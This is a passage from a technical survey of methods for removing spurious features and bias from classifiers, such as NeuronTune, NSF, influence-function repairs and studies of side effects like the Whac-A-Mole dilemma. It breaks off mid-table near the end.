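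The last row of the table shows a simpler method, the concept bottleneck, which scores each text by how closely it matches a list of named concepts and trains a classifier on those scores alone. On Gemma-2-9B, its worst-group accuracy equalled that of the best feature-removal method. The case for removing features is therefore stronger when nobody can write a suitable list of concepts in advance.

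### NeuronTune: using the network's errors

People can't inspect every network, and many networks have no autoencoder. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, choose last-layer units from the network's own mistakes. For each unit and each class, they compute a spuriousness score on held-out data:

spuriousness = median activation on misclassified examples of the class − median activation on correctly classified ones

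In Waterbirds, for example, a dataset of water and land birds pasted onto photographs of water or land, a network that relies on the background will misclassify waterbirds mostly when they appear on land. If a unit for land backgrounds has a median activation of 2.0 on those errors and 0.1 on correctly classified waterbirds, its score is the difference, 1.9. A unit for webbed feet might have medians of 0.6 and 1.8, giving a score of −1.2.

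NeuronTune zeroes every unit that has a positive score for any class, then retrains the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each class. It repeats both steps several times. The scores for landbirds are also necessary because a unit that responds to water backgrounds is most active on misclassified landbirds.

Influence scores cannot be used to make this distinction at the last layer of a binary classifier, because they rank the units in the same order whatever inputs are used. NeuronTune avoids this problem by comparing activations. Zheng and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model, a positive NeuronTune score identifies units that still contribute to the wrong answer when the spurious correlation no longer holds.

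Useful units can also receive positive scores. The network may misclassify landbirds whose feet look webbed, so the unit for webbed feet could be more active on misclassified landbirds than on correctly classified ones, and NeuronTune would then delete it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that most units mix relevant and spurious information, and they do not claim that the deleted units are purely spurious.

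The table gives worst-group accuracy on two image datasets and two text datasets. The middle column shows how much retraining achieves by itself.

| Dataset (spurious attribute) | Original | Retrained, all units kept | NeuronTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| CelebA, blond hair (gender) | 47.2% | 53.9% | 83.1% |
| MultiNLI, relation between sentences (negation) | 67.9% | 63.4% | 72.1% |
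| CivilComments, toxic comments (mention of a demographic group) | 57.4% | 81.5% | 82.4% |

Removing units accounted for almost all of the effect on CelebA, but retraining the last layer was enough on CivilComments. Tests of removal methods should therefore include a version that only retrains. Average accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.6 points on all four datasets.

NeuronTune needs no group labels, but it does need data that the network was not trained on. When Zheng and colleagues computed the scores on the training set, worst-group accuracy was only 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA, because a network makes few informative errors on examples it has memorised.

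Removing the units worked better than weakening them. In a version that used half of the held-out data for retraining, full removal gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.3% on CelebA. Reducing the units' activations to a fifth of their original values gave 71.5%, no better than leaving them unchanged (73.0%). This is plausible because retraining can make the weights on those units five times as large and restore their effect.

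### Neutralizing Spurious Features: using distances between examples

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for examples that seem out of place in their own class. Their method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), also needs no group labels.

In their simplified setting, one feature equals +1 in one class and −1 in the other. A spurious feature equals +s or −s and agrees with the class in a share ρ of the training examples. The average example of the positive class is then

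(1, (2ρ − 1)s)

and the average of the other class is its mirror image. An example whose spurious feature agrees with its class is always closer to its own class average. A conflicting example from the positive class, (1, −s), is closer to the wrong average if

(2ρ − 1)s² > 1

If the spurious feature agrees with the class 95% of the time, this requires s to be above 1.05, so the spurious feature only has to be slightly stronger than the real one. If they agree 75% of the time, s must be above 1.41. When the condition holds, distance perfectly separates the conflicting examples in this setting.

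The method then proceeds as follows:

1. In each class, find the examples that are closer to the average of another class.
2. Average those examples and the remaining ones separately, and take the midpoint between the two averages. With ρ = 0.95, the spurious feature has an ordinary average of 0.9s in the positive class, but the midpoint is zero.
3. Learn a multiplier and an offset for each feature that move all examples towards the midpoint of their class. The spurious feature has a midpoint of zero in both classes, so its best multiplier is zero, which amounts to ablation. The real feature keeps its values of +1 and −1.
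4. Train the classifier further on the transformed features, using a balanced sample.

Li and colleagues report that NSF raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 20% over ordinary training on four image and text benchmarks and a medical dataset, and that it runs in a few minutes.

NSF assumes that the spurious feature is the stronger one, which limits what it can find. If this assumption fails, no examples look out of place and the method skips the class, even though the classifier may still rely partly on the spurious feature. Real classes also contain mislabelled and unusual examples, which can lie close to the wrong average without sharing any spurious attribute and would distort the midpoint.

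### Vision transformers

Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and pass information between them. Their neurons are hard to interpret, so autoencoder features are attractive here too. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained autoencoders on every layer of three such networks and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. The researchers and 16 people from outside the field also rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret in every layer.

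To explain a prediction, the researchers start with the last-layer features that matter most for the class. In each earlier layer, they select the features that most strongly affect those already chosen. Averaged over different numbers of features, the selected features reproduced 94% of the class score in a standard vision transformer, while neurons selected in the same way reproduced 61%. Deleting a feature from such a list should therefore noticeably affect the prediction.

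The researchers used these lists to remove spurious correlations from ImageNet classifiers by hand. For example, if a classifier recognised freight cars partly by graffiti, a person could switch off the graffiti feature and keep those for wheels and doors. But the classifier might then rely more on another shortcut, such as rails.

### What each method needs

| Method | What identifies the attribute | Group labels for removal | Human judge | Other requirements |
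|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | A person reads the features in use | No | Yes | Autoencoders |
| CircuitLasso | A person reads the features with large regression weights | No | Yes | An autoencoder |
| SAEBench's automated test | A probe predicts the attribute | Yes | No | An autoencoder |
| NeuronTune | Units are more active on errors | No | No | Conflicting examples in held-out data |
| NSF | Examples lie near the wrong class average | No | No | Conflicting examples in training data; a strong attribute |

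Neither NeuronTune nor NSF could have repaired the profession classifier with the data that SHIFT used, because it contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession never conflicted. SHIFT can work without conflicting examples because a person knows that gender should not determine someone's profession. This knowledge matters for protected attributes in general. NeuronTune and NSF remove whatever correlates with errors or unusual examples, which may be gender, a camera setting, or a real but difficult part of the class.

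NeuronTune deletes ordinary units that mix several concepts, so it depends on retraining to recover what was useful in them. Autoencoder features are easier to read, but one concept may be spread over many of them, so it is worth training a new probe for gender on what remains before relying on the removal of a few gender features.

All of these methods still need group labels for the final test, because worst-group accuracy cannot be computed without them. The smallest group determines how many labels are needed. With 100 test examples in that group, a measured accuracy of 85% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±7 points, which is too wide to distinguish most of the retrained models for Gemma-2-9B from one another.

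## Tracing bias to training examples

NeuronTune and NSF use conflicting examples to look for the features behind a skew. A developer can also delete the examples themselves, correct their labels or change their weights. To choose which examples to change, the developer needs to know how removing each one would affect the model's bias. A training-data influence function estimates this effect without retraining the model.

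### The effect of removing one example

Training looks for parameters θ (the weights and the intercept) that minimise the average loss over n examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

At the minimum, θ̂, the gradient of R is zero. Koh and Liang give the loss of one example z a small extra weight ε and work out how far the minimum moves:

1. At the new minimum, θ̂ + Δ, the gradient of the new total is zero: ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
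2. For a small shift, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) ≈ HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how quickly the gradient changes in each direction.
3. Ignoring products of ε and Δ leaves HΔ ≈ −ε∇L(z, θ̂), so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
4. The example had a weight of 1/n, so removing it means setting ε = −1/n. The parameters then shift by (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
5. Any quantity M that depends smoothly on the parameters changes by its own gradient times this shift:

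change in M ≈ (1/n) × ∇M(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The last factor is large for examples that the model fits badly. The inverse Hessian enlarges the parameter shift in directions where it barely raises the loss on the other examples, and the gradient of M measures how much the shift changes the quantity of interest.

Koh and Liang used the loss on a test example as M. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 children who had not returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was hard to see from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But when they computed influence for one misclassified child, the four children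 left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

### A case with one weight

The same formula works when M is a bias measure. Suppose a model with no intercept predicts whether the person in a picture is painting from gender alone. Its score is w × x, where x is +1 for women and −1 for men. In the training data, 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men are painting, so 80 pictures match the usual pattern and 20 conflict with it.

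The best fit gives women a probability of 0.8 and men 0.2, which requires w = log 4 = 1.39. Let M be the difference between these probabilities, 0.6. Then

- the gradient of M is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32
- the Hessian is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- the gradient of the loss is −0.2 for a matching picture and 0.8 for a conflicting one.

Removing one matching picture should change the gap by (1/100) × 0.32 × (1/0.16) × (−0.2) = −0.0040, and removing one conflicting picture should change it by +0.0160. Retraining after each removal gives changes of −0.0040 and +0.0162, respectively.

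For several examples, the standard estimate is the sum of the individual estimates. It gets worse as the group grows:

| Matching pictures removed | Estimated change in gap | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| 10 | −0.040 | −0.044 |
| 40 | −0.160 | −0.267 |
| 60 | −0.240 | −0.600 |

The sum leaves out the added weight that each removal gives the remaining pictures. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found a similar pattern in real datasets. The estimates correlated well with the actual effects of removing groups, even when the errors were large. They also showed theoretically that this correlation need not hold in general. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) attributes the problem to the first-order approximation and proposes an approximation that includes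 interactions between examples.

The formula also requires a measure that changes smoothly, so M uses probabilities instead of decisions. As a result, M can leave out amplification that arises only at the threshold. In the example, the probabilities reproduce the 60-point gap exactly, but the decisions widen it to 100 points. One could remove 59 matching pictures and retrain without changing any decision. A repair that lowers M therefore still has to pass a test on the model's decisions.

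### Dropping the most harmful examples

In *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) rank training examples by their estimated effect on the gap M between groups. They compute H⁻¹∇M once and multiply it by each example's loss gradient, which takes much less computation than inverting the Hessian H for every example. They then add the estimated shifts for the worst examples to the model's parameters, without retraining.

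Dropping every example that widens the gap minimizes the linear estimate, but in practice Sattigeri and colleagues got better results by dropping only the top k. In the painting example, every matching picture widens the gap, so removing all 80 would leave only women who don't paint and men who do, and retraining on those would completely reverse the bias.

On Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, the method reduced the gap in positive predictions between women and men from 0.18 to 0.01. For a toxicity classifier built on BERT, it reduced the gap from 0.246 to 0.011. The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the two classes) fell only from 58.4% to 57.1%, but it had little room to fall because guessing would give 50%.

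The method needs a validation set with group labels, both to compute the influence scores and to choose k. An unrepresentative validation set would distort both. Sattigeri and colleagues say that the training data can serve instead, but that a separate set works better.

Some models have a fairness penalty in their training loss. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Wang and Liu, 2022) splits each training example's influence on such a model into a part from the ordinary loss and a part from the penalty. Training only on the examples with the most influence through the penalty reduced unfairness but also lowered accuracy.

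### Fast Model Debias

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, measure bias with pairs of examples that differ in the protected attribute. The method has three steps:

1. Build counterfactual pairs from a small outside dataset. For census records, this means switching the gender entry and keeping everything else. For photographs, Chen and colleagues pair a man and a woman who have the same label and similar other attributes. The bias is the average absolute difference in predicted probability within a pair, from 0 to 1.
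2. Use the influence function to rank the training examples by their effect on this bias.
3. Shift the parameters as if the most harmful examples had been absent. A variant replaces each harmful example with its counterfactual, which removes the difference between their two loss gradients.

The first test used a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 8s, where colour matched the digit in 95% of the training examples. The most harmful examples were among that 95%, and the most helpful came from the 5% where colour and digit conflicted. Unlearning 50 examples raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 65% to 91%.

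A faster version skips the ranking and applies the counterfactual update to the outside pairs. It therefore needs no training data and removes bias without identifying the training examples that caused it. The main results appear to use this version. It updates only the last layer of the networks. The table gives values before and after the update. In Colored MNIST, each digit usually has a particular colour, and the percentage is the share of training examples that follow this pattern.

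| Task | Accuracy | Bias | Time | Time for rival methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 99.5% | 38.6% → 71.7% | 0.586 → 0.303 | 59 s | 661–1,799 s |
| Colored MNIST, 95% | 77.6% → 89.3% | 0.259 → 0.119 | 56 s | 724–1,714 s |
| Adult, gender | 85.4% → 81.9% | 0.0195 → 0.0005 | 2.5 s | 13–1,292 s |
| Adult, race | 84.6% → 83.8% | 0.0089 → 0.0013 | 2.5 s | 13–1,304 s |
| CelebA, blond hair | 94.9% → 93.4% | 0.421 → 0.072 | 191 s | 24,180–67,620 s |
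| CelebA, attractive | 77.4% → 81.0% | 0.370 → 0.127 | 187 s | 24,420–67,560 s |

Worst-group accuracy for blond hair rose from 47.4% to 87.2%. On the Adult dataset, four of the seven competing methods were more accurate for gender and two were more accurate for race, although Chen and colleagues describe their method as the best in both accuracy and bias.

A model with low counterfactual bias can still treat groups differently. In another test on Adult, the repaired model had a counterfactual bias of 0.002 for gender, but its rates of positive predictions for men and women still differed by 14 percentage points. Switching the gender entry leaves occupation and marital status unchanged, and the model can still use these as substitutes for gender.

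Anyone implementing the paper's method should check the formulas against at least one retraining. The printed parameter update omits the factor 1/n, although the Hessian is an average over the n examples, and two formulas for the effect on bias have opposite signs.

### Fragile estimates in deep networks

Chen and colleagues also tried updating more than the last layer on Colored MNIST. Accuracy was 71% with one layer, 74% with two and 61% with three, while the run time rose from 4 seconds to 496. Accuracy likely dropped because the derivation assumes a loss with a single minimum. This holds for the last layer when its input features are fixed, but not for a whole network.

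Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured how well influence estimates agree with retraining. For one badly misclassified test image per network, they removed each of the 40 most influential training examples in turn and continued training from the existing parameters. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

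| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

For a test image with a typical loss, the correlation for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 was only 0.09. Weight decay often raised the correlation, especially in small networks. In a tiny network trained on flower measurements, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without.

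On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but the retrained models were unreliable too. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one test picture fell by 0.68, a change that can easily hide the effect of removing one picture out of 1.2 million. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) went back over the earlier experiments to look for the cause of the fragility, and examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate the estimates.

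A repair can work even if the influence estimates behind it are poor. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and bias after the update, so those results remain valid even if the estimates were rough. Using the estimates to identify which examples caused the bias is much riskier. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies what additive estimates hide within a group, warns against treating them as definitive evidence about individual examples. A simple safeguard is to delete the top-ranked examples, retrain with several seeds, and compare the result with deleting the same number of random examples from the same classes.

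### Self-influence: finding examples that contradict the bias

The methods so far need group labels or counterfactual pairs. Self-influence needs neither, because it measures an example's effect on its own loss:

self-influence(z) = ∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Dividing this by n gives an estimate of how much the loss on z would rise if z were removed from the training data. In the painting example, the value before dividing is 0.2²/0.16 = 0.25 for a matching picture and 0.8²/0.16 = 4 for a conflicting one. If a matching picture is removed, the model can still learn to predict it from the other pictures, but few of them help it predict a conflicting one.

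Koh and Liang used self-influence to find mislabelled emails, which also contradict most of the data. They flipped 10% of the labels in a spam dataset and then repaired it. This took fewer manual checks when they started with the emails that had the highest self-influence than when they started with those that had the highest loss or checked at random.

*A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to biased image datasets, but at first it mostly failed. In fully trained networks, usually fewer than a quarter of the selected pictures were conflicting. Unlike a mislabelled picture, a conflicting one still shows the right object, so once a network has learned what seagulls look like, a picture of a seagull in a desert no longer stands out.

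The remedy is to measure self-influence early in training, when the network has learned the shortcut but little else. Hall and colleagues found the strongest amplification in the same period. The full procedure is:

1. Train a new network for five passes through the data, with a loss function that favours easy examples and so strengthens the bias.
2. In each class, select the 100 examples with the highest self-influence, computed at the last layer.
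3. Repeat this with three random starting points and keep only the examples selected every time.
4. Fine-tune all layers of the original biased network on these examples, together with random batches from the rest of the data.

At this stage, the formula no longer gives a valid estimate of the effect of removing an example, because training has not reached a minimum, but the score can still be used to rank examples.

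The table gives accuracy on unbiased test sets, except for Waterbirds, where it gives worst-group accuracy. Corrupted CIFAR-10 links each class to a type of image distortion.

| Dataset (share of conflicting examples) | Ordinary training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (0.5%) | 71.8% | 75.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (0.5%) | 20.5% | 26.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (5%) | 40.2% | 49.3% |
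| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (50%) | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (90%) | 76.0% | 73.6% |
| Waterbirds | 68.7% | 87.6% |

With ten classes and 90% conflicting examples, distortion and class are unrelated, so there is no bias to remove. In that setting, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while three other methods for biased data scored 9 to 13 points below ordinary training. Self-influence can also improve a network already trained with another method. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting examples, it raised the accuracy of a network trained with SelecMix, which blends contradictory examples, from 40.1% to 46.2%.

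An example with high self-influence may be either mislabelled or correct but rare. A developer should correct or delete mislabelled examples and give the rare ones more weight. If the data contain many wrong labels, fine-tuning on the selected examples would teach the network those mistakes, so it is worth checking a sample of them first.

### Reweighting with group labels

When group labels are available, reweighting can directly target a gap between groups. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how removing a training example would change each group's total loss. An example counts as harmful if its removal would help the disadvantaged group more than the advantaged one. The first version of the method considers only examples whose removal would help one group and hurt the other, and gives them all the same lower weight. The second version gives each harmful example its own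 weight, minimizing the total reduction in weight needed to achieve a chosen share of the estimated fairness gain, subject to a limit on the overall loss. Both versions then retrain the model on the reweighted data.

Yang and colleagues tested logistic regression on seven datasets with four fairness measures, for a total of 28 combinations. Individual weights cut unfairness by more than half in 19 of them, and uniform weights did so in 17. With individual weights, accuracy rose on four datasets, stayed the same on one and fell by about one point on the other two.

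The results for a small neural network were less consistent. On COMPAS, the gap in positive predictions between racial groups fell from 16.0 to 8.4 points, and accuracy fell from 62.0% to 61.7%. On Adult, the gender gap fell only from 19.3 to 17.3 points. The tables have no error bars, so it is unclear which of the smaller differences would hold with another random seed.

IFFair compares the groups' total losses, not their averages, so a much larger group can dominate the comparison. It also computes each group's loss from the training labels, so it inherits any unfairness in them.

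### Detecting biased labels

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested whether influence can reveal wrong labels concentrated in one class. They took about 11,800 handwritten 4s and 9s, relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s, and trained a small convolutional network. For each training example, they computed its average influence across all the test pictures the network misclassified. To save computation, they used only the diagonal of the Hessian.

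At one threshold, the method found nearly 90% of the wrong labels and flagged 0.4% of the correct ones. With these proportions, about 96% of the flagged examples would be mislabelled.

The method worked less well on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The researchers changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative and trained a ResNet18. Mislabelled X-rays tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled ones also had high scores. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training examples were mislabelled, which Jørgensen and colleagues consider better than chance. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single test image. Even if 20% of all training labels were wrong, three or more of ten random examples would be mislabelled about a third of the time. The real share was lower because the researchers changed only positive labels,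 so chance would produce this result less often.

The method also depends on correct test labels. If doctors overlook a disease more often in women, in both the training and the test data, a model that correctly detects it in a woman may be scored as wrong, and the correctly labelled training examples that taught it to do so then appear harmful. The test set therefore needs independent labels, for instance from specialists who reread a few hundred X-rays. Real labelling bias may also be harder to find than randomly flipped labels. If annotators mislabel almost every example of a certain kind, the wrong labels agree with one another and no longer stand out.

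### Examples or features

Changing the training examples makes sense when only a limited part of the data is faulty, such as wrong labels or a distorted sample like the four children in the hospital data. It also works when conflicting examples exist but are too few, because the developer can give them more weight or collect more of them. Deleting matching examples is a poorer choice when the bias is present in most of the data. In the painting example, closing the gap this way would require discarding 60 of the 100 pictures.

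Reweighting examples cannot help when the protected attribute and the class always coincide, as in the biographies where every professor is male and every nurse is female. The developer then needs new examples, counterfactual pairs or a method such as SHIFT that removes the gender features. The developer can also remove features when the training data are no longer available, but removing a feature affects every input that activates it.

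For some skews, neither repair is appropriate. If the cause is a misplaced intercept, as it may be in the synthetic data of Leino and colleagues, the skew doesn't come from any particular training example.

If the labels are in doubt, they should be checked before any features are removed. NeuronTune, for example, relies on the network's errors. If the labels are biased, some of these apparent errors are correct predictions, and the method could delete the units that made them possible.

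## Checking for side effects of removal

Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy, and a Stanford AI Lab blog post gives two familiar explanations. The remaining features may be too noisy to predict the class on their own, so that even the best classifier is less accurate without the spurious one. Removal may also damage useful features along with the spurious one. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that accuracy can fall even when neither explanation applies.

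### Harm from removing a redundant feature

In this setting, the target y is a weighted sum of the core features z, with no noise. The spurious feature s is also a weighted sum of the core features, so it adds no information. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. The model uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is also what gradient descent finds in linear regression if it starts from zero.

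One of their examples has three core features:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃

s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

The only training example is z = (1, 0, 0), with s = 1 and y = 2. A model without s gives z₁ a weight of 2 and the other features a weight of zero, because they were zero in the training example. A model with s can instead give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each. This also fits the example, and the sum of squares is 2 instead of 4. Its predictions are

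z₁ + s = 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

By luck, the weight on z₂ is exactly right, but the weight on z₃ has the wrong sign.

| New case (z₁, z₂, z₃) | True y | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Removing s and retraining therefore makes predictions less accurate for a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and more accurate for one whose members differ mainly in z₃. (A sentence in the paper mistakenly swaps these two groups.) If z₂ and z₃ vary independently around zero, removal raises the average squared error when the variance of z₂ is more than three times that of z₃.

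Khani and Liang's Proposition 1 gives the general condition. Both models are correct in the directions in which the training examples vary, so they differ only in the other, unseen directions. There, the model without s predicts no effect, while the model with s predicts an effect based on its learned weight for s. Removing s raises the error if the model with s is more accurate in those directions, which happens when the learned weight has the same sign as the relation between s and y there and is less than twice the weight that best fits that relation. In the example, the learned weight is 1, and the best weight is 1 for the group that varies in z₂ and −1 for the group that varies in z₃.

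Balancing the data so that s and y are unrelated does not prevent the harm. Suppose there are four training examples, one for each combination of y = ±1 and s = ±1. Each example has its own core feature, with a value of 1 if s and y agree and 2 if they conflict. Fitting the examples that agree takes larger core weights, so using s reduces those weights more than it increases the others. The model therefore gives s a weight of 3/7, although s does not predict y at all in these data. The effect of removing s again depends on the unseen directions. Khani and Liang prove that knowing every value of s and y in the training and test data is generally not enough to tell whether removal will help.

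### Results on real data

To test this, Khani and Liang gave models the spurious feature as an extra input. In Double-MNIST, each picture shows two handwritten digits side by side. The task is to name the left digit, and the extra input is the label of the right one, which matches the left digit in 90% of cases. In CelebA, the task is to detect lipstick, and the extra input indicates whether the person wears earrings. They trained small neural networks on 1,000 labelled pictures and averaged the results over 50 runs. The last column of the table shows the results of a remedy, self-training.

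| Group (share of data) | With the feature | Feature removed | After self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST, all | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Same digits (90%) | 96.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Different digits (10%) | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| CelebA, all | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings (52.0%) | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Only earrings (3.4%) | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
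| Only lipstick (28.8%) | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both (15.8%) | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Average accuracy fell by a point or less, but accuracy for individual groups changed by up to 26 points. Removal helped the smallest and worst-served groups, so many developers would accept the trade-off. However, it appears to have overcorrected on CelebA. In the true labels, lipstick is 47 points more common among people with earrings. The original model widened this gap to 52 points, and removing the feature narrowed it to about 35. B rose slightly, from 3.2 to 4.0 points.

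For toxic comments, the spurious features were 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black". Removing them lowered a logistic regression's accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. The largest gap between terms in the detection rate for toxic comments fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points. The model's accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, but its accuracy on toxic ones fell by 40. Part of this drop may reflect bad labels, since annotators had marked comments such as "username is gay" as toxic.

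Self-training uses unlabelled data to recover the lost accuracy. The model with the spurious feature predicts labels for the unlabelled examples, and a new model without the feature then trains on both the real and the predicted labels. Khani and Liang prove that, in the linear setting, the new model makes the same predictions as the old one.

That guarantee also has a drawback. In the three-feature example, the self-trained model would have the weights 2, 2 and −2, so it would keep the large error on z₃. It no longer needs s as an input because it has learned to compute s from the core features. If s were a protected attribute, the model would have learned a proxy for it. Self-training did better than the theory suggests on CelebA, where it kept most of the gains for the worst groups, but it lost most of them on Double-MNIST. Labelling more data is safer where possible, since the gap between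 the models with and without the feature shrank on Double-MNIST as the training set grew.

### Deletion with and without retraining

Khani and Liang retrain the model after removing a feature, but the expert method of Leino and colleagues does not, so the kind of harm to look for is different.

In the three-feature example, deleting s without retraining leaves only the weight of 1 on z₁, so the model predicts 1 instead of 2 for its own training example. Adding the mean contribution of s to the intercept corrects that prediction but not others. For z = (3, 0, 0), the retrained model correctly predicts 6, while the model with only its intercept corrected predicts 4.

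Without retraining, the effect of deleting a feature is easy to calculate, so a developer can list in advance which held-out cases will change class. Retraining can recover useful information, as it did after SHIFT, but it can also increase the weight on other spurious features.

Khani and Liang show this with two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. The target and the training example are the same as before. The table also shows the result of deleting s₂ without retraining.

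| Model | Weight on s₁ | Resulting weights on z₁, z₂, z₃ (correct: 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both spurious features | 2/3 | 2, −2, −2 |
| s₂ removed, retrained | 1 | 2, −3, 0 |
| s₂ removed, not retrained | 2/3 | 4/3, −2, 0 |

The two spurious features had both contributed to fitting the training example. Retraining without s₂ shifts part of its contribution to s₁, which increases the error on z₂. The same happened in CelebA on a smaller scale. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour as an input but kept earrings, accuracy for people with only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

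### The Whac-A-Mole study

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested whether existing repair methods have this problem. They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting cars onto city or country backgrounds next to a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training data, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of pictures, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of pictures, and neither matches in 0.25%.

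The table shows two methods that use labels for the shortcuts. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, and SUBG discards examples until all groups are equally large. The accuracies are calculated from the published gaps.

| Training | Usual mix | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
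| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| SUBG, background labels | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| SUBG, object labels | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| SUBG, both labels | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Every method that corrected for one shortcut did worse when the other was misleading. Worst-group accuracy may not show this at all. With object labels, SUBG raised worst-group accuracy by two points, but its accuracy on cars where only the background was unusual fell by 49 points. Using both labels avoids the problem, but SUBG then has to discard nearly all the data because the rarest combination has so few examples.

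JTT gives more weight to examples that a briefly trained network gets wrong, so the shortcut it corrects for depends on that network's early mistakes. After one pass through the data, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of test pictures and the object in 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. JTT therefore corrected mainly for the background when the brief training lasted one pass and mainly for the object when it lasted two, and each time the other shortcut became stronger. NeuronTune and self-influence also depend on what a network gets wrong, so they could be misled in the same way.

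Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When the researchers added a similar watermark to all the validation pictures, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

Their evidence that repairs on ImageNet strengthen other shortcuts is weaker. Training on pictures with altered textures reduced the reliance on texture, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. The class has 50 validation pictures, so this difference amounts to three pictures. The drop in accuracy on pictures with mismatched backgrounds grew by only half a point.

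Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *MiMu* that image transformers trained on pictures with both background and watermark shortcuts did better on altered test pictures than those trained with background shortcuts alone. Removing the watermarks from such a dataset would thus leave the model with only the background shortcut, which is stronger and more harmful.

Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which changes each known shortcut in a separate set of training pictures. It trains one last layer for each kind of change and another classifier to set each layer's weight for a new picture. On UrbanCars, accuracy was at least 90% in every column of the table. But a developer has to know all the shortcuts in advance.

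### Incomplete sets of interventions

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives when fixing one shortcut hurts a group. It studies edits to training pictures, such as replacing the background at random, that stop a shortcut from predicting the label.

In a simplified logistic model, a feature that agrees with the label in a fraction ρ of training examples has strength log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). A group's margin is the strength of the core feature, plus the strengths of the shortcuts that agree with the label in that group, minus the strengths of those that conflict with it. The model classifies the group correctly if the margin is positive. An intervention sets a shortcut's strength to zero.

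Suppose the core feature agrees with the label in 90% of training examples, the background in 95% and a watermark in 80%. Their strengths are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39.

| Group | No intervention | Random watermarks | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
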